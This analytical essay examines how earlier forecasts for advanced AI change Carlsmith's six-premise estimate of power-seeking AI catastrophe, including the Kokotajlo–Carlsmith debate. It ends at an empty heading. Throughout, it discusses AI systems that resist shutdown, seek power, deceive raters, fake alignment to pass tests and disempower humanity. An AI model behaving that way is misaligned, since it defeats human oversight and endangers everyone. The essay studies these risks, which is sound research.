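# How the Expected Arrival Date of Advanced AI Changes Estimates of Alignment Difficulty and Pressure to Deploy

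## The premises of the argument and where a date enters

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the concern is about misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its designers did not intend and resists correction because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any objective. Alignment research is the attempt to build systems that do not behave this way.

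Forecasters also disagree about when such systems will arrive. They call their expectations "timelines", and many timelines have shortened considerably since 2021. Many people assume that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, while others think the date matters little or that a late arrival could be worse. Separating the argument for the danger into its premises helps show what they disagree about.

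The best-known version comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070. In plain words:

1. People will be able to build APS systems (defined below) at a cost they can bear.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
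4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. That power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and an APS system has all three properties. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model covers the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could,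 what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

Carlsmith gives examples of systems that do not meet the conditions. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chooses its output to advance some objective.

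The bar for an APS system is lower than the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something like AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Carlsmith avoided the term AGI, remarking that some people use it for "you know, the big AI thing; real AI; the special sauce". A system that was superhuman at hacking and strategy but poor at most office work could still be an APS system. Nearly every published forecast concerns something more demanding than an APS system.

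Premise 1, the date premise, is about capability. Premise 3, the alignment-difficulty premise, is about how hard a technical problem is. The deployment premises, which are premise 2 and the part of premise 4 about people releasing misaligned systems, are about human decisions. Premise 5 is about whether people can contain the damage once it starts, and premise 6 is a value judgement.

The sorting is imperfect. Premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and that attractiveness depends on customers, regulators and rivals as well as on engineering. Premise 2 can also hold when nobody wants a dangerous system. In Carlsmith's example, if people can only make flammable tables, there are incentives to make them, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

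Carlsmith judged each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. This gives a conditional probability, written P(B | A), which is the chance of B given A. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the street is wet on 35% of days. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 10% chance of a rainy day with a wet street, but the true figure must be close to 30%, since rain wets streets. The 30% should instead be multiplied by the chance of a wet street given rain. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities in this way and got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, a figure he raised to above 10% in May 2022.

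### A deadline and an arrival date

"By 2070" applies to all six premises, but only premise 1 is about when something becomes possible. The other five are about what follows once it is. Carlsmith's reason for choosing 2070 was unrelated to technology. He wanted to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He wrote that the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving in any particular period, although timing can affect how much we can learn about future risks from today's systems.

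Premise 1 is true whether APS systems become possible in 2028 or 2068, because it sets a deadline rather than an arrival date. Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises have to cover both dates and every date between them.

The 2070 deadline also affects the estimate because disasters take time. If advanced AI arrives in 2068, premises 4 and 5 have only two years to come true before the deadline, compared with forty-two years if it arrives in 2028. Carlsmith noted that his figures were for 2070 in particular and that a later deadline would raise them. This effect would exist even if alignment were exactly as hard in 2028 as in 2068, so it should be kept separate from any claim that early arrival makes alignment harder.

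### The forecasts of 2021 and of 2026

Carlsmith spent little time on forecasting and relied on a few outside estimates. One came from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a benchmark and extrapolated from trends in machine learning. Another came from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a Metaculus figure from early 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can score AGI predictions, gives the result of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The most recent forecast, of 10 November, is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates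 much earlier.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, cited by Carlsmith in 2021 | "Transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Above 65% by 2070 |
| Metaculus, April 2021, cited by Carlsmith | A first publicly known AGI | Median 2038 |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | APS systems, possible and affordable to build | 65% by 2070 |
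| Metaculus, early 2026, reported by TechBullion | AGI, with no definition given | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026, reported by Lee | AI that beats a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, Lifland and colleagues | A "superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI | Likely during 2027 |
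| The same | "Top-expert-dominating AI", better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates in the last column run from 2027 to 2070, and much of that spread comes from the middle column. A 2017 survey that Carlsmith cited shows how far wording alone can move a forecast. Depending on the phrasing, experts gave a median chance above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. When asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%.

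None of the 2026 milestones is the same as the APS threshold. A superhuman AI researcher would have advanced capability, since scientific research is on Carlsmith's list, and it would probably have to plan, but it might not be strategically aware. The Institute's milestone requires far more breadth than Carlsmith does, so APS systems could exist many years before the AGI its panel was forecasting. The Institute also asked its panel to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the 2050 median is itself conditional. Some forecasts don't define their milestone at all. Lee's main example is the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. Its list of predictions ends with just "AGI 2027".

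Metaculus is the only forecaster here with both an earlier and a later estimate, and its estimate has changed less than the headlines suggest. TechBullion reports that the median was about fifty years away in 2020 and has since moved to 2033. But Carlsmith found a median of 2038 on the site in April 2021, so either nearly all of the change happened within about a year, before his report came out, or the two figures answer different questions. By his figure, the median date moved five years earlier over roughly five years.

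The AI Futures Project's dates have moved much more, and in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly.

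The change came from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much the AI company Anthropic's own models speed up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the main finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

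A forecast that changes this much because of one report should have a wide margin of error. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the part an outsider would most want to check. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry, their modelling may contain errors, and they have not settled why their earlier model missed. Their methods give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 below 50%.

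In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the whole approach relies too heavily on tests. He compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's test results would suggest. His criticism of tests has some merit, because they favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the one company METR examined, and the length of task an AI can finish is a different quantity from the pace of a company's research, so his findings and METR's could both be true.

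The Institute's panel may err on the late side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored older predictions against the last 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This near-term record does not establish when AGI will arrive, but it is a reason not to assume that 2050 is a more sensible estimate than 2027.

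### A spread of dates

A serious forecast spreads probability over many years, so a single year summarizes it poorly. In the Metaculus forecast, for example, a quarter of the probability falls by 2029, another quarter between then and 2033, and the remaining half after 2033, possibly long after. Someone who hears "2033" will probably mistake this for a prediction that the event will happen within a year or two of that date.

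These spreads usually have a long right tail, because AI can arrive only so soon but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The most likely year is then earlier than the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore name different years if one gives the most likely year and the other gives the median. The November forecast's 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also leaves a 35–65% chance for 2028 or later, and Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 left 35% for later or never.

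When forecasters "shorten their timelines", they move probability from later years to earlier ones. This can also change the estimates for the argument's other premises. Carlsmith's figure for the alignment-difficulty premise, for example, is in effect an average over the possible arrival years up to 2070, weighted by how likely each year is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the premise has a 60% chance of being true if APS systems arrive before 2035 and a 30% chance if they arrive later. A forecaster who thinks early arrival is 25% likely should then give the premise a 37.5% chance, and one who thinks it is 75% likely should give the premise 52.5%. The two forecasters agree on how likely the premise is given either arrival date and disagree only about the date. If the premise were equally likely in both cases, their estimates would be the same.

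### Two questions

The first question is therefore whether an earlier date changes the later premises, and in which direction. It might leave less time for research and increase the pressure to release, but it might also help in ways that offset these effects. The 60% and 30% are invented placeholders for estimates that people have to justify.

The second question is whether anyone can estimate the premises one at a time. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, which require APS systems to arrive by 2070 but don't specify a year. Anyone who raises premise 1 from 65% to 95% because of the news of 2026, and leaves the other five probabilities unchanged, is assuming that the arrival date doesn't affect them.

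Carlsmith warned of a related error. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith's appendix gives a small example of how the premises depend on each other. When he dropped premise 2 from the chain, his estimate for the alignment-difficulty premise fell from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying.

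The dependence can also run the other way, from the premises to the date. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they published the forecast partly to persuade companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, the same human caution that affects the deployment premises will also have delayed the arrival date.

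## Carlsmith's 2070 estimate, recalculated for an earlier date

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, they give:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 is the product of these probabilities. Somebody who now expects APS systems much sooner than he did could replace the 65% with a higher figure and multiply again. The other numbers may need to change too, because some of his reasons for them involve time.

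### The reasons behind the numbers

Carlsmith put premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, at 80%. Much of what people want from AI, such as running a company or a research project, seems to need planning and a broad grasp of how the world works. The available training methods may also produce these abilities even if developers don't aim for them. For example, it will be hard to keep a model trained on huge amounts of internet text from learning about its own strategic situation.

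The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that narrow, specialised programs do the work without adding up to an APS system. He took this seriously because his impression was that people have a poor record when they claim that a task requires some humanlike ability. But narrow programs might still add up to an APS system. He imagines a company that hands its strategy to four programs: one writes plans, another predicts the earnings from each plan, a third predicts whether human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and the last splits the plan into tasks. Together the four act as a system that tries to increase the company's earnings, though none of them does so alone.

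None of this depends directly on a date, but if APS systems arrive within a few years, developers will probably build them with methods much like today's, and people can already study what those methods produce. Carlsmith had to guess about methods up to 49 years ahead.

Carlsmith gave premise 3, the alignment-difficulty premise, a probability of 40%. It concerns practical alignment, which requires only that a system not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. Full alignment requires this in every physically possible situation. He expected full alignment to be very difficult with anything like current machine learning, but found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge.

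Part of the problem is that developers train systems on stand-ins for what they want. Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave at Harvard in March 2022, used the example of people rating an AI's behaviour out of ten. High ratings are a decent sign of good behaviour today, but a much more capable system could earn them by deceiving or manipulating the raters. A system that scores well in training may also have learned a different objective. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting food, sex and status, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

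Carlsmith also had reasons to think the problem might be manageable. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking may solve much of it. Ordinary tests should reveal many problems before release, and the threat of regulation, lawsuits or personal harm gives companies a reason to hold back a system they have doubts about. An AI that pretended to be aligned could get past the tests, but only some kinds of AI would have a motive to pretend, and people would be watching for it. But managers who overrate their control of a very profitable system may be tempted to release it, and competition may push some to release a system they know is risky.

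Carlsmith mentioned calendar time once in these reasons, in a parenthesis. He wrote that developers do not directly control or understand the objectives of the systems they train, but that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". The 40% is therefore already lower because he expected decades of alignment research, although he did not say by how much. If APS systems arrived in 2030, researchers would have had only nine of those years, and most of that reduction would disappear unless the research went unusually fast.

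Carlsmith gave 65% to premise 4, that deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are probably building systems that would seek power once released, and someone will be tempted to use them. However, Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots first, and strong pressure from markets, regulators and self-interest to avoid disasters on that scale. He weighed this against the large number of developers and their very different levels of caution. He was also pessimistic about international cooperation, citing climate change. He expected the less responsible developers to start using unsafe systems and others to feel pressure to follow or be left behind.

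Warning shots help only if people have time to respond to them. That time runs from the first harmful failures to the first systems capable of a catastrophe, so it depends more on takeoff speed than on the arrival date. An early arrival followed by slow progress could leave more time to respond than a late arrival followed by a very fast takeoff.

Takeoff speed also matters for premise 5, which Carlsmith put at 40%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of humanity, and Carlsmith thought people might still contain the problem at that stage, especially if takeoff were slow. Premise 6, which he put at 95%, has no obvious connection with dates.

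### If arrival by 2070 were certain

The third column of the table shows the result if APS systems are certain to be possible by 2070 and nothing else changes. The last column is only an illustration, with invented figures for premises 2 and 3.

| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Premise 1 certain | Premises 2 and 3 higher as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 100% | 100% |
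| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 4. Deployment and great damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 7.9% | 14.1% |

Certainty about premise 1 raises the total by about half, the most that changing that premise alone can do. With premise 1 at 95%, the total is 7.5%. Carlsmith wrote that his numbers would rise if he conditioned on the development of sufficiently advanced systems.

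By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10%, and a change of mind about the arrival date can hardly explain the whole increase. Certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and reaching 10% through that premise alone would require a probability of 127%. He had also suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Adding two points gives 9.9%. If certainty about arrival made those scenarios more likely in the same proportion, the total would be 11%, but Carlsmith would have had to go from 65% to complete certainty in about a year.

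Carlsmith's talk at Harvard supports a different explanation. He told the audience that his numbers had gone up "especially for premises two through five", which leaves out the date premise. He gave no new figure for any single premise, said he had not pinned his estimates down, and did not say what evidence had changed them.

The individual changes need not have been large to double the product of the six probabilities. For example, with premise 1 still at 65%, raising premises 2 to 5 to 95%, 47%, 77% and 47% is enough for a product of 10%.

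The last column of the table shows a bigger shift. Someone who expects an early APS system to come from today's methods, which already lean towards planning agents, might raise premise 2 to 95%. If they also think a short period of alignment research makes premise 3 likelier, they might raise it to 60%. The total is then 14%, nearly three times the original. Treating the date premise as certain multiplies the original estimate by 1.54 and raising premise 3 multiplies it by 1.5, so the alignment-difficulty premise matters almost as much here as the date premise.

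Early arrival could also lower premise 3. Carlsmith allowed that timelines affect how much evidence today's systems provide about future ones. If the dangerous systems are only a few years off, they will probably resemble the ones researchers can already study, which would make some of today's research more useful. If that lowered premise 3 from 40% to 26%, it would cancel the whole effect of setting premise 1 to 100% and return the total to 5.1%.

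### The date inside the later premises

The forecasts for the later premises can change even if premise 1 stays at 65%, because the 40% for the alignment-difficulty premise is an average over the possible arrival years. Written out in full:

P(premise 3 | arrival by 2070) = the sum, over every year *t* up to 2070, of P(arrival in *t* | arrival by 2070) × P(premise 3 | arrival in *t*)

For simplicity, this leaves premise 2 out.

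Suppose two forecasters both give premise 1, arrival by 2070, a probability of 65%. One puts 20% on the years before 2035 and 45% on the years after, while the other puts 45% before 2035 and 20% after. Both accept the invented chances for premise 3 used earlier, 60% for an arrival before 2035 and 30% for a later one. The forecaster who expects a late arrival should then give premise 3 a probability of 39%, close to Carlsmith's figure, and the other should give it 51%. With Carlsmith's figures for everything else, their totals are 5.0% and 6.5%.

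Most forecasting news in 2026 concerned changes of a few years within the next decade. Someone already nearly sure that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 would barely have changed their estimate for premise 1 in response, but might still have had good reason to change their estimate for premise 3.

The 7.9% therefore applies to someone who is certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 but otherwise shares Carlsmith's 2021 views, including his view of how the probability of arrival is spread over the decades. It isn't an estimate of the risk if they arrive in 2028. That estimate would need a new probability for the alignment-difficulty premise, because there would be only seven years of research after 2021 instead of as many as forty-nine. It would also need new probabilities for premises 4 and 5, if only because the damage would have much longer to happen before 2070.

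### An example with two dates

A different mistake is possible when several premises depend on the date. As an invented example, suppose that APS systems are certain to arrive and are equally likely to arrive early or late. If they arrive early, there is a 90% chance that developers deploy whatever they have and a 60% chance that it is misaligned. If they arrive late, these chances are 60% and 20%. Suppose also that deployment and misalignment are independent once the date is known.

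| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Misalignment | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 54% | 12% | 33% |

The chance that developers deploy a misaligned system is 54% if advanced AI arrives early and 12% if it arrives late, which averages to 33%. Multiplying the correct overall chances of deployment (75%) and misalignment (40%) gives 30%, which is three percentage points too low because early arrival makes both more likely.

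The general formula uses the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Write *d(T)* for the probability of deployment if the arrival date is *T*, *m(T)* for the probability of misalignment, and E for the average over all the dates, weighted by how likely each one is. Then:

P(deployment and misalignment) = E[*d(T)* × *m(T)*] = E[*d(T)*] × E[*m(T)*] + Cov(*d(T)*, *m(T)*)

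In the example, deployment is always 15 points from its average and misalignment is always 20 points from its own, in the same direction. Their covariance is therefore 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, which accounts for the missing three points. If developers were also more or less likely to release misaligned systems than aligned ones for reasons unrelated to the date, the formula would need to include the average covariance between deployment and misalignment within each date.

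The correction can be zero or negative. If misalignment had a 40% chance on either date, the covariance would be zero and the simple product of 30% would be right. If early arrival made misalignment less likely, say 20% early and 60% late, the true figure would be 27%, and multiplying separate estimates would overstate the risk. Multiplying can therefore make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how the arrival date affects each premise.

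The error from multiplying averages grows with the number of steps whose probabilities depend on the arrival date. Suppose the original example had a third step, in which people fail to contain the damage, with a 50% chance after an early arrival and a 30% chance after a late one. The averages would then be 75%, 40% and 40%, and their product would be 12%. The correct answer would be 15.3%, which is more than a quarter higher. With two steps, the correct answer was a tenth higher.

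Using properly conditional probabilities removes the error. The chance of deployment is 75%. Deployment is more likely after an early arrival, so if developers do deploy, the chance that arrival was early rises from 50% to 60%. The chance of misalignment given deployment is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, and the chance of both is 75% × 44% = 33%. Starting with misalignment gives the same result, because the chance of misalignment is 40%, the chance of deployment given misalignment is 82.5%, and their product is also 33%.

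So a chain like Carlsmith's can handle any amount of dependence between the premises, as long as the estimator assumes the earlier premises when assigning each probability. In practice, it is easy to leave out that assumption. To arrive at 44% in the example, someone would have to consider how deployment changes their estimate of the date, and then how that date changes the probability of misalignment, rather than think about misalignment in general.

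A correct chain can also go out of date. Suppose news raises the chance of early arrival from 50% to 80%. The chance of deployment and misalignment together becomes 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 46%. The 75% and 44% estimates were right before the news but are now too low, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about how developers behave or how hard alignment is on either date.

### How far the premises depend on each other in Carlsmith's figures

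Carlsmith published one pair of numbers that allows a check on how strongly he thought two premises were connected. They are his 40% for the alignment-difficulty premise with premise 2 assumed and his 35% without it. The drop looks small, but it hides a larger one. Since he gave premise 2 an 80% chance, the 35% has to be an average in which the 40% counts for four fifths:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × *x* = 35%

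This gives *x* = 15%. On his figures, the alignment-difficulty premise has a 40% chance of being true when the incentives to build APS systems are strong and a 15% chance when they are not. He presumably rounded his figures, so the 15% is approximate. If he had mistakenly used 35% instead of 40% in the six-step chain, the total would have been 4.5% rather than 5.1%.

Carlsmith published no such pair for the arrival date, so readers can't tell from his report how much he thought an early arrival would change any of the later premises. He remarks that the main arguments don't require any particular date, but their premises could still be more likely for some dates than for others.

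Carlsmith also calculated the total using low-end and high-end guesses for each premise, which gave a range from about 0.1% to about 40%. He then ran a rough simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each premise from a plausible range and multiplied the values together. This narrowed the range a bit, but he warned that it "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations".

The two-date example shows why. If the simulation draws each premise's probability independently, it pairs a high value for the alignment-difficulty premise with a low value for premise 4 as often as with a high one, and many of the extremes cancel out. If early arrival raises both probabilities, high values should occur together, and so should low ones. Independent draws then make the range too narrow and the average too low.

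Carlsmith was quite uncertain even without this. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In the talk, he said his estimate could reach 40% or more. Reviewers of the report disagreed even more widely. Some put the probability at 70% or 80% by 2070, while others gave very low estimates.

### Whether six premises are too many

Another part of the "multiple stage fallacy" objection is that the total may depend more on how many steps the argument is divided into than on the danger itself. Carlsmith listed two problems besides the failure to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if some of the premises are false.

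Reluctance to assign high probabilities has a large effect on the final estimate. Someone who cautiously gives 60% to every premise gets 4.7% from a chain of six, which is close to Carlsmith's result, but 22% from a chain of three. The failure of imagination is the error that involves dates, and it is the same mistake as in the two-date example. Someone who supposes that alignment has turned out to be hard should also suppose that advanced AI probably arrived early, and should therefore raise the probability of deployment. Someone who judges each premise separately will miss this adjustment.

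Other critics object to breaking catastrophe, rather than safety, into a chain of necessary conditions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists the things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this framing may lead readers to estimates that are too low, and that it would be better to ask how to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It compares this with a complaint by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that there may be many separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough.

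Carlsmith's method can also be applied to the steps needed for safety, which could change the estimate considerably. Suppose that humanity stays safe only if researchers solve alignment in time, the leading companies use the solution, and nobody else builds an unsafe system later. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of safety is 34% and the chance of something going wrong is 66%, even though 70% is not a very pessimistic figure for any of the three. But this result depends on all three steps being necessary, and they may not be. For instance, the world could survive a company that ignores the solution if its system turned out to be harmless or other people managed to shut it down.

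Carlsmith replied that an argument with very few premises has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many steps, and a possible bias in one method does not show that another method is better. He accepted that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and the extra point or two was meant to account for this. But he thought the premises captured his main uncertainties, and said he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if one of them were false.

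Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, which are that APS systems become possible (65%), that alignment is much harder (35%), and that deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The result is again about 5%, but this is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his probabilities consistent with it. The exact product is slightly under 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. The shorter version can't really be less likely, since it requires fewer things to be true, so the gap presumably comes from rounding.

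Carlsmith's other rewrites list the ways humanity could avoid this kind of catastrophe and put the chance of doing so at 95%. They guard against people being more sceptical of gloomy statements than of cheerful ones. They can't reveal a bias caused by the number of premises, because each probability is just 100% minus one of the original figures, and any single false premise still counts as enough for safety.

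By the following year Carlsmith was less confident in the structure of his estimate. In the Harvard talk he said that the number of premises one includes can be arbitrary, and that he was somewhat concerned that his own set-up was pushing the answer down.

Using fewer premises would not solve the problem of dates. The three-premise version's 20% combines deployment, damage and disempowerment into one figure that still assumes only arrival by 2070, though each of the three may vary with the arrival date. A forecaster can instead estimate the later premises separately for each period in which APS systems might arrive, calculate a total for each period, and average the totals, weighted by how likely each period is. This requires several times as many probabilities. But two people who disagree about how hard alignment will be if APS systems arrive in 2030, for example, at least have the same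 situation in mind.

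## Kokotajlo and Carlsmith on arrival by 2035

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, tried a rough version of this in 2021 for a single period, the years up to 2035. Carlsmith had posted his draft on the forum LessWrong and asked for feedback. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Kokotajlo wrote that a total of 5% seemed to fail a sanity check. He reasoned as follows:

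1. There is at least an X% chance that people build APS systems by 2035.
2. If they do, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 50%.
3. The chance of a catastrophe by 2035 is therefore at least half of X.
4. The chance by 2070 must be significantly higher still.

Kokotajlo's own X was 60. He thought any value below 30 was unreasonable, and guessed that Carlsmith would accept at least 10. Those values give 30%, 15% and 5% respectively from early arrivals alone. Step 3 is slightly too strong, because systems built in 2034 might not cause a catastrophe until 2040, but the comparison with Carlsmith still holds if the catastrophe happens before 2070.

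Even an X of 10 is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's total. He gave arrival by 2070 a 65% chance, which would leave 55% for arrival between 2035 and 2070. If arrival by 2035 carried a 50% risk, it would account for 5 points of his 5.14% total, leaving 0.14 points for all later arrivals. The risk given a later arrival would then be about a quarter of 1%. It's hard to believe that the risk could fall that far because the systems came in 2040 instead of 2034.

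Carlsmith agreed that estimating the risk for different dates and takeoff speeds can be a helpful consistency check. He objected to step 2 because it wasn't clear to him that arrival by 2035 would make a catastrophe at least 50% likely.

Later figures show how far below 50% Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from early arrival had to be. In December 2021 he published *Reviews of "Is power seeking AI an existential risk"*, which included a review by Kokotajlo, and the two argued about timelines again under it. Kokotajlo read Carlsmith's figures as a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with his own 50%, and Carlsmith used both numbers in his reply. With a 20% chance of arrival by 2030 and a total risk of 5.1%, the risk after such an arrival can be at most 26%, even if every later arrival is harmless. If later arrivals are half as risky as early ones, the two risks are about 12% and 6%.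 Carlsmith's revised total of 10% would allow a risk of up to 50% for early arrivals, but again only if later ones carried no risk.

### What an early date would change

Kokotajlo took Carlsmith's optimism to depend on a series of safeguards, from noticing deceptive systems before release to limiting the damage afterwards. He thought most of these safeguards need time, so they would be weak or missing if APS systems arrived by 2035.

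Warning shots are harmful but survivable AI failures that show people the danger. Kokotajlo expected fewer of them if advanced AI arrives early, and said he would argue there would be none. This would mainly raise the probability of premise 4, that deployed systems do great damage, because without warning shots Carlsmith loses one of his main reasons for doubting it. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defined a warning shot by its effect on a large share of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. If Kokotajlo still meant this, his claim that there would be none is less extreme than it sounds, since harmful incidents could happen without changing many minds.

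He also expected less time for prestigious people to start taking the risk seriously. The outside pressures that Carlsmith counted on to hold companies back are weak if regulators and the public don't believe in the danger. An early date would therefore raise the probability of premise 4, and also of premise 3, because misaligned systems would look more attractive to deploy.

His third mechanism was faster takeoff. He argued that if developers reach APS systems early, they could quickly get much more capable ones by scaling up a bit more. He added that AI would probably take less time to pass through the range of human ability. This matters most for premise 5, because the systems could gain the ability to disempower humanity before anyone had responded to the first disasters.

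An early arrival would be evidence that scaling works very well. In this case the danger comes from the scaling, which would make takeoff fast, rather than from the date. If companies agreed to wait five years, researchers and governments would gain that time, but scaling would work as well as before and takeoff might be just as fast when it came.

Kokotajlo thought a fast takeoff would give the people overseeing AI systems less time to study them. They would understand less about how to make a system safe, which would raise the probability of premise 3, and they would be more likely to miss a problem before release, which would raise the probability of premise 4. This argument applies to the arrival date only to the extent that the date is linked to takeoff speed. His separate point that there would be little time for alignment research depends on the date directly.

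Finally, he expected institutions to be as incompetent as they were in 2021, citing the handling of COVID. Even if warning shots came, he thought people would patch over the problems, delay the catastrophe a little at best, and turn AI risk into a partisan issue where the truth would be hard to find. This would raise the probability of premises 4 and 5. But it makes an early arrival worse than a late one only if institutions would improve in the meantime, and partisan division could also get worse.

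These effects overlap a good deal. A fast takeoff would reduce the number of warning shots and the time to study the systems, so anyone who estimates five separate increases and multiplies them will count takeoff speed several times.

Kokotajlo conceded that the length of timelines does not affect whether AI systems try to deceive people or whether they are willing to disempower humanity. But he thought the arrival date does affect their ability to disempower humanity, because of takeoff speed.

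Kokotajlo's concession on deception matters for premise 3, because pretending to be aligned is one of the main ways a misaligned system can look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith had doubted that many systems would both have a motive to pretend and escape detection. In Kokotajlo's account, only the chance of detection still depends on the date, since overseers with less time will catch less. He may have conceded too much, though, because early systems could be more or less inclined to deceive than late ones if their training methods differ.

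### Carlsmith's four replies

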